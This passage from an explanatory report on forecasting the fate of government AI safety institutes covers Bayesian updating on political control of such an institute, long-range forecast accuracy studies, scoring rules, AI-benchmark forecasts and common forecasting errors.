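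*Bayes' rule* combines these numbers. Of 1,000 imaginary centers, 700 are controlled and 35 of them publish such a finding. The other 300 are free, and 120 of them publish one. The chance that a center that published is controlled is therefore

(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40) = 0.035 / 0.155 ≈ 23 percent.

If the forecaster then reclassified the center as working on a changed mandate, its chance of being politically directed in 2031 would fall from 41 to 24 percent.

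A year without such a finding would raise the chance of control only from 70 to 79 percent, because an independent center would often publish nothing controversial either. One unwelcome report is therefore much stronger evidence than one year without any, though the evidence would accumulate over several such years.

It also matters which company the finding concerns. The administration has quarreled with Anthropic, so a controlled center might readily criticize that company's models. If the chance of such criticism from a controlled center were 30 percent instead of 5, a critical report on Anthropic would lower the chance that the center is controlled only to 64 percent.

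### How well long-range forecasts do

Very few studies have scored political forecasts over twenty years or more. The best evidence comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which used forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997, for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The questions were whether particular countries would officially become nuclear powers, and whether particular borders would change or regions secede. The last outcomes were known in 2022.

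| Average Brier score, 25 years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Historical frequency | Always "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders and secession | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat everyone else and raised fewer false alarms. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over other forecasters. Both groups still beat the historical frequency. This is impressive because that column uses the frequencies that actually occurred, which nobody knew in 1997.

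This is encouraging but thin evidence for forecasts about institutions. The researchers say that the samples were small, the forecasters were rushed, and the questions were deliberately chosen for slow change. In an earlier, larger project, Tetlock found that experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation on leadership turnover and policy changes, even over a few years. A body's legal survival is more like a national border, while its access to models and its choice of director are more like the questions the experts struggled with. The closure column for 2046 may therefore be more reliable than the columns for direction and hollowing out.

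The study also found that people who saw a real risk within five years tended not to raise their estimates enough for longer periods. A 10 percent risk every five years compounds to 41 percent over 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵), which feels too high to many people. A yearly table does this calculation automatically.

Averaging enough forecasts also beat the typical individual forecaster, and the gain was largest at 25 years. If five people each fill in the table of yearly rates alone and then average their results, the average should be more accurate than most of their own forecasts.

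For rare disasters, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the *logarithmic score*, which is −ln(f) when an event given probability f happens. Suppose an institute hides a finding and people die. A forecaster who gave this a 1 percent chance has a Brier score of 0.98, which looks only a little worse than the 0.81 of one who gave it 10 percent. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the overconfident forecaster does twice as badly.

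Recent AI forecasts cover only a year or so, but they matter because the pace of AI progress affects how long tests stay useful. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. For Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the forecast was 20 points too low. Hacking is one of the abilities that the British and American bodies test most, so a forecaster should expect their tests to stop being useful sooner than a typical survey suggests.

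Some bold individual predictions, such as Musk's, erred in the other direction. This is a reason to prefer the median of many forecasts to the most quotable one, while allowing that the median may be too slow.

### Errors to expect

Survivorship bias is the easiest mistake to make, because failures are hard to remember. Lewis suggests that old American agencies seem durable partly because people have forgotten defunct ones such as the Grain Futures Administration and the U.S. Shipping Board. Someone who studies nonprofit AI evaluators in 2036 by looking only at those still open will overrate how long such groups last, so it would help to list all of today's evaluators now.

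Favorite analogies bias a forecast when the forecaster chooses them after deciding on the answer. Someone who fears political control will think of Argentina's statistics office, and someone who trusts scientists will think of the battery additive affair. Structured analogies partly solve this problem.

A large dataset can still contain too few independent cases. *Agency termination in the UK* (2015) studied a single announcement in October 2010, when a new British government proposed a large cut in the number of public bodies, and found that advisory bodies were about five times as likely as others to be on the list of proposed cuts. When one decision can close dozens of bodies at once, hundreds of bodies amount to far fewer independent tests, and a steady yearly rate doesn't show the risk that many bodies will close in the same year.

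People also *mistake noise for a trend*. Suppose ten AI institutes each have a steady 15 percent chance of a serious dispute in any year. Over three years, the chance that at least one has disputes in two or more years is about 47 percent. Journalists would naturally describe that institute as declining, although its risk never changed. The rule that a change must last until the next yearly count removes some of these false alarms.

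Finally, *a forecast can change the outcome*. If Congress reads that the American center has a 64 percent chance of closing by 2046, it may pass a law to protect it, which would make the forecast look too pessimistic. The same forecast could discourage recruits and make closure more likely. The best remedy is to publish conditional forecasts, such as a 40 percent chance of closure by 2036 if the center has no statute and 22 percent if Congress passes one in early 2027. The forecaster then scores only the forecast whose condition was met.
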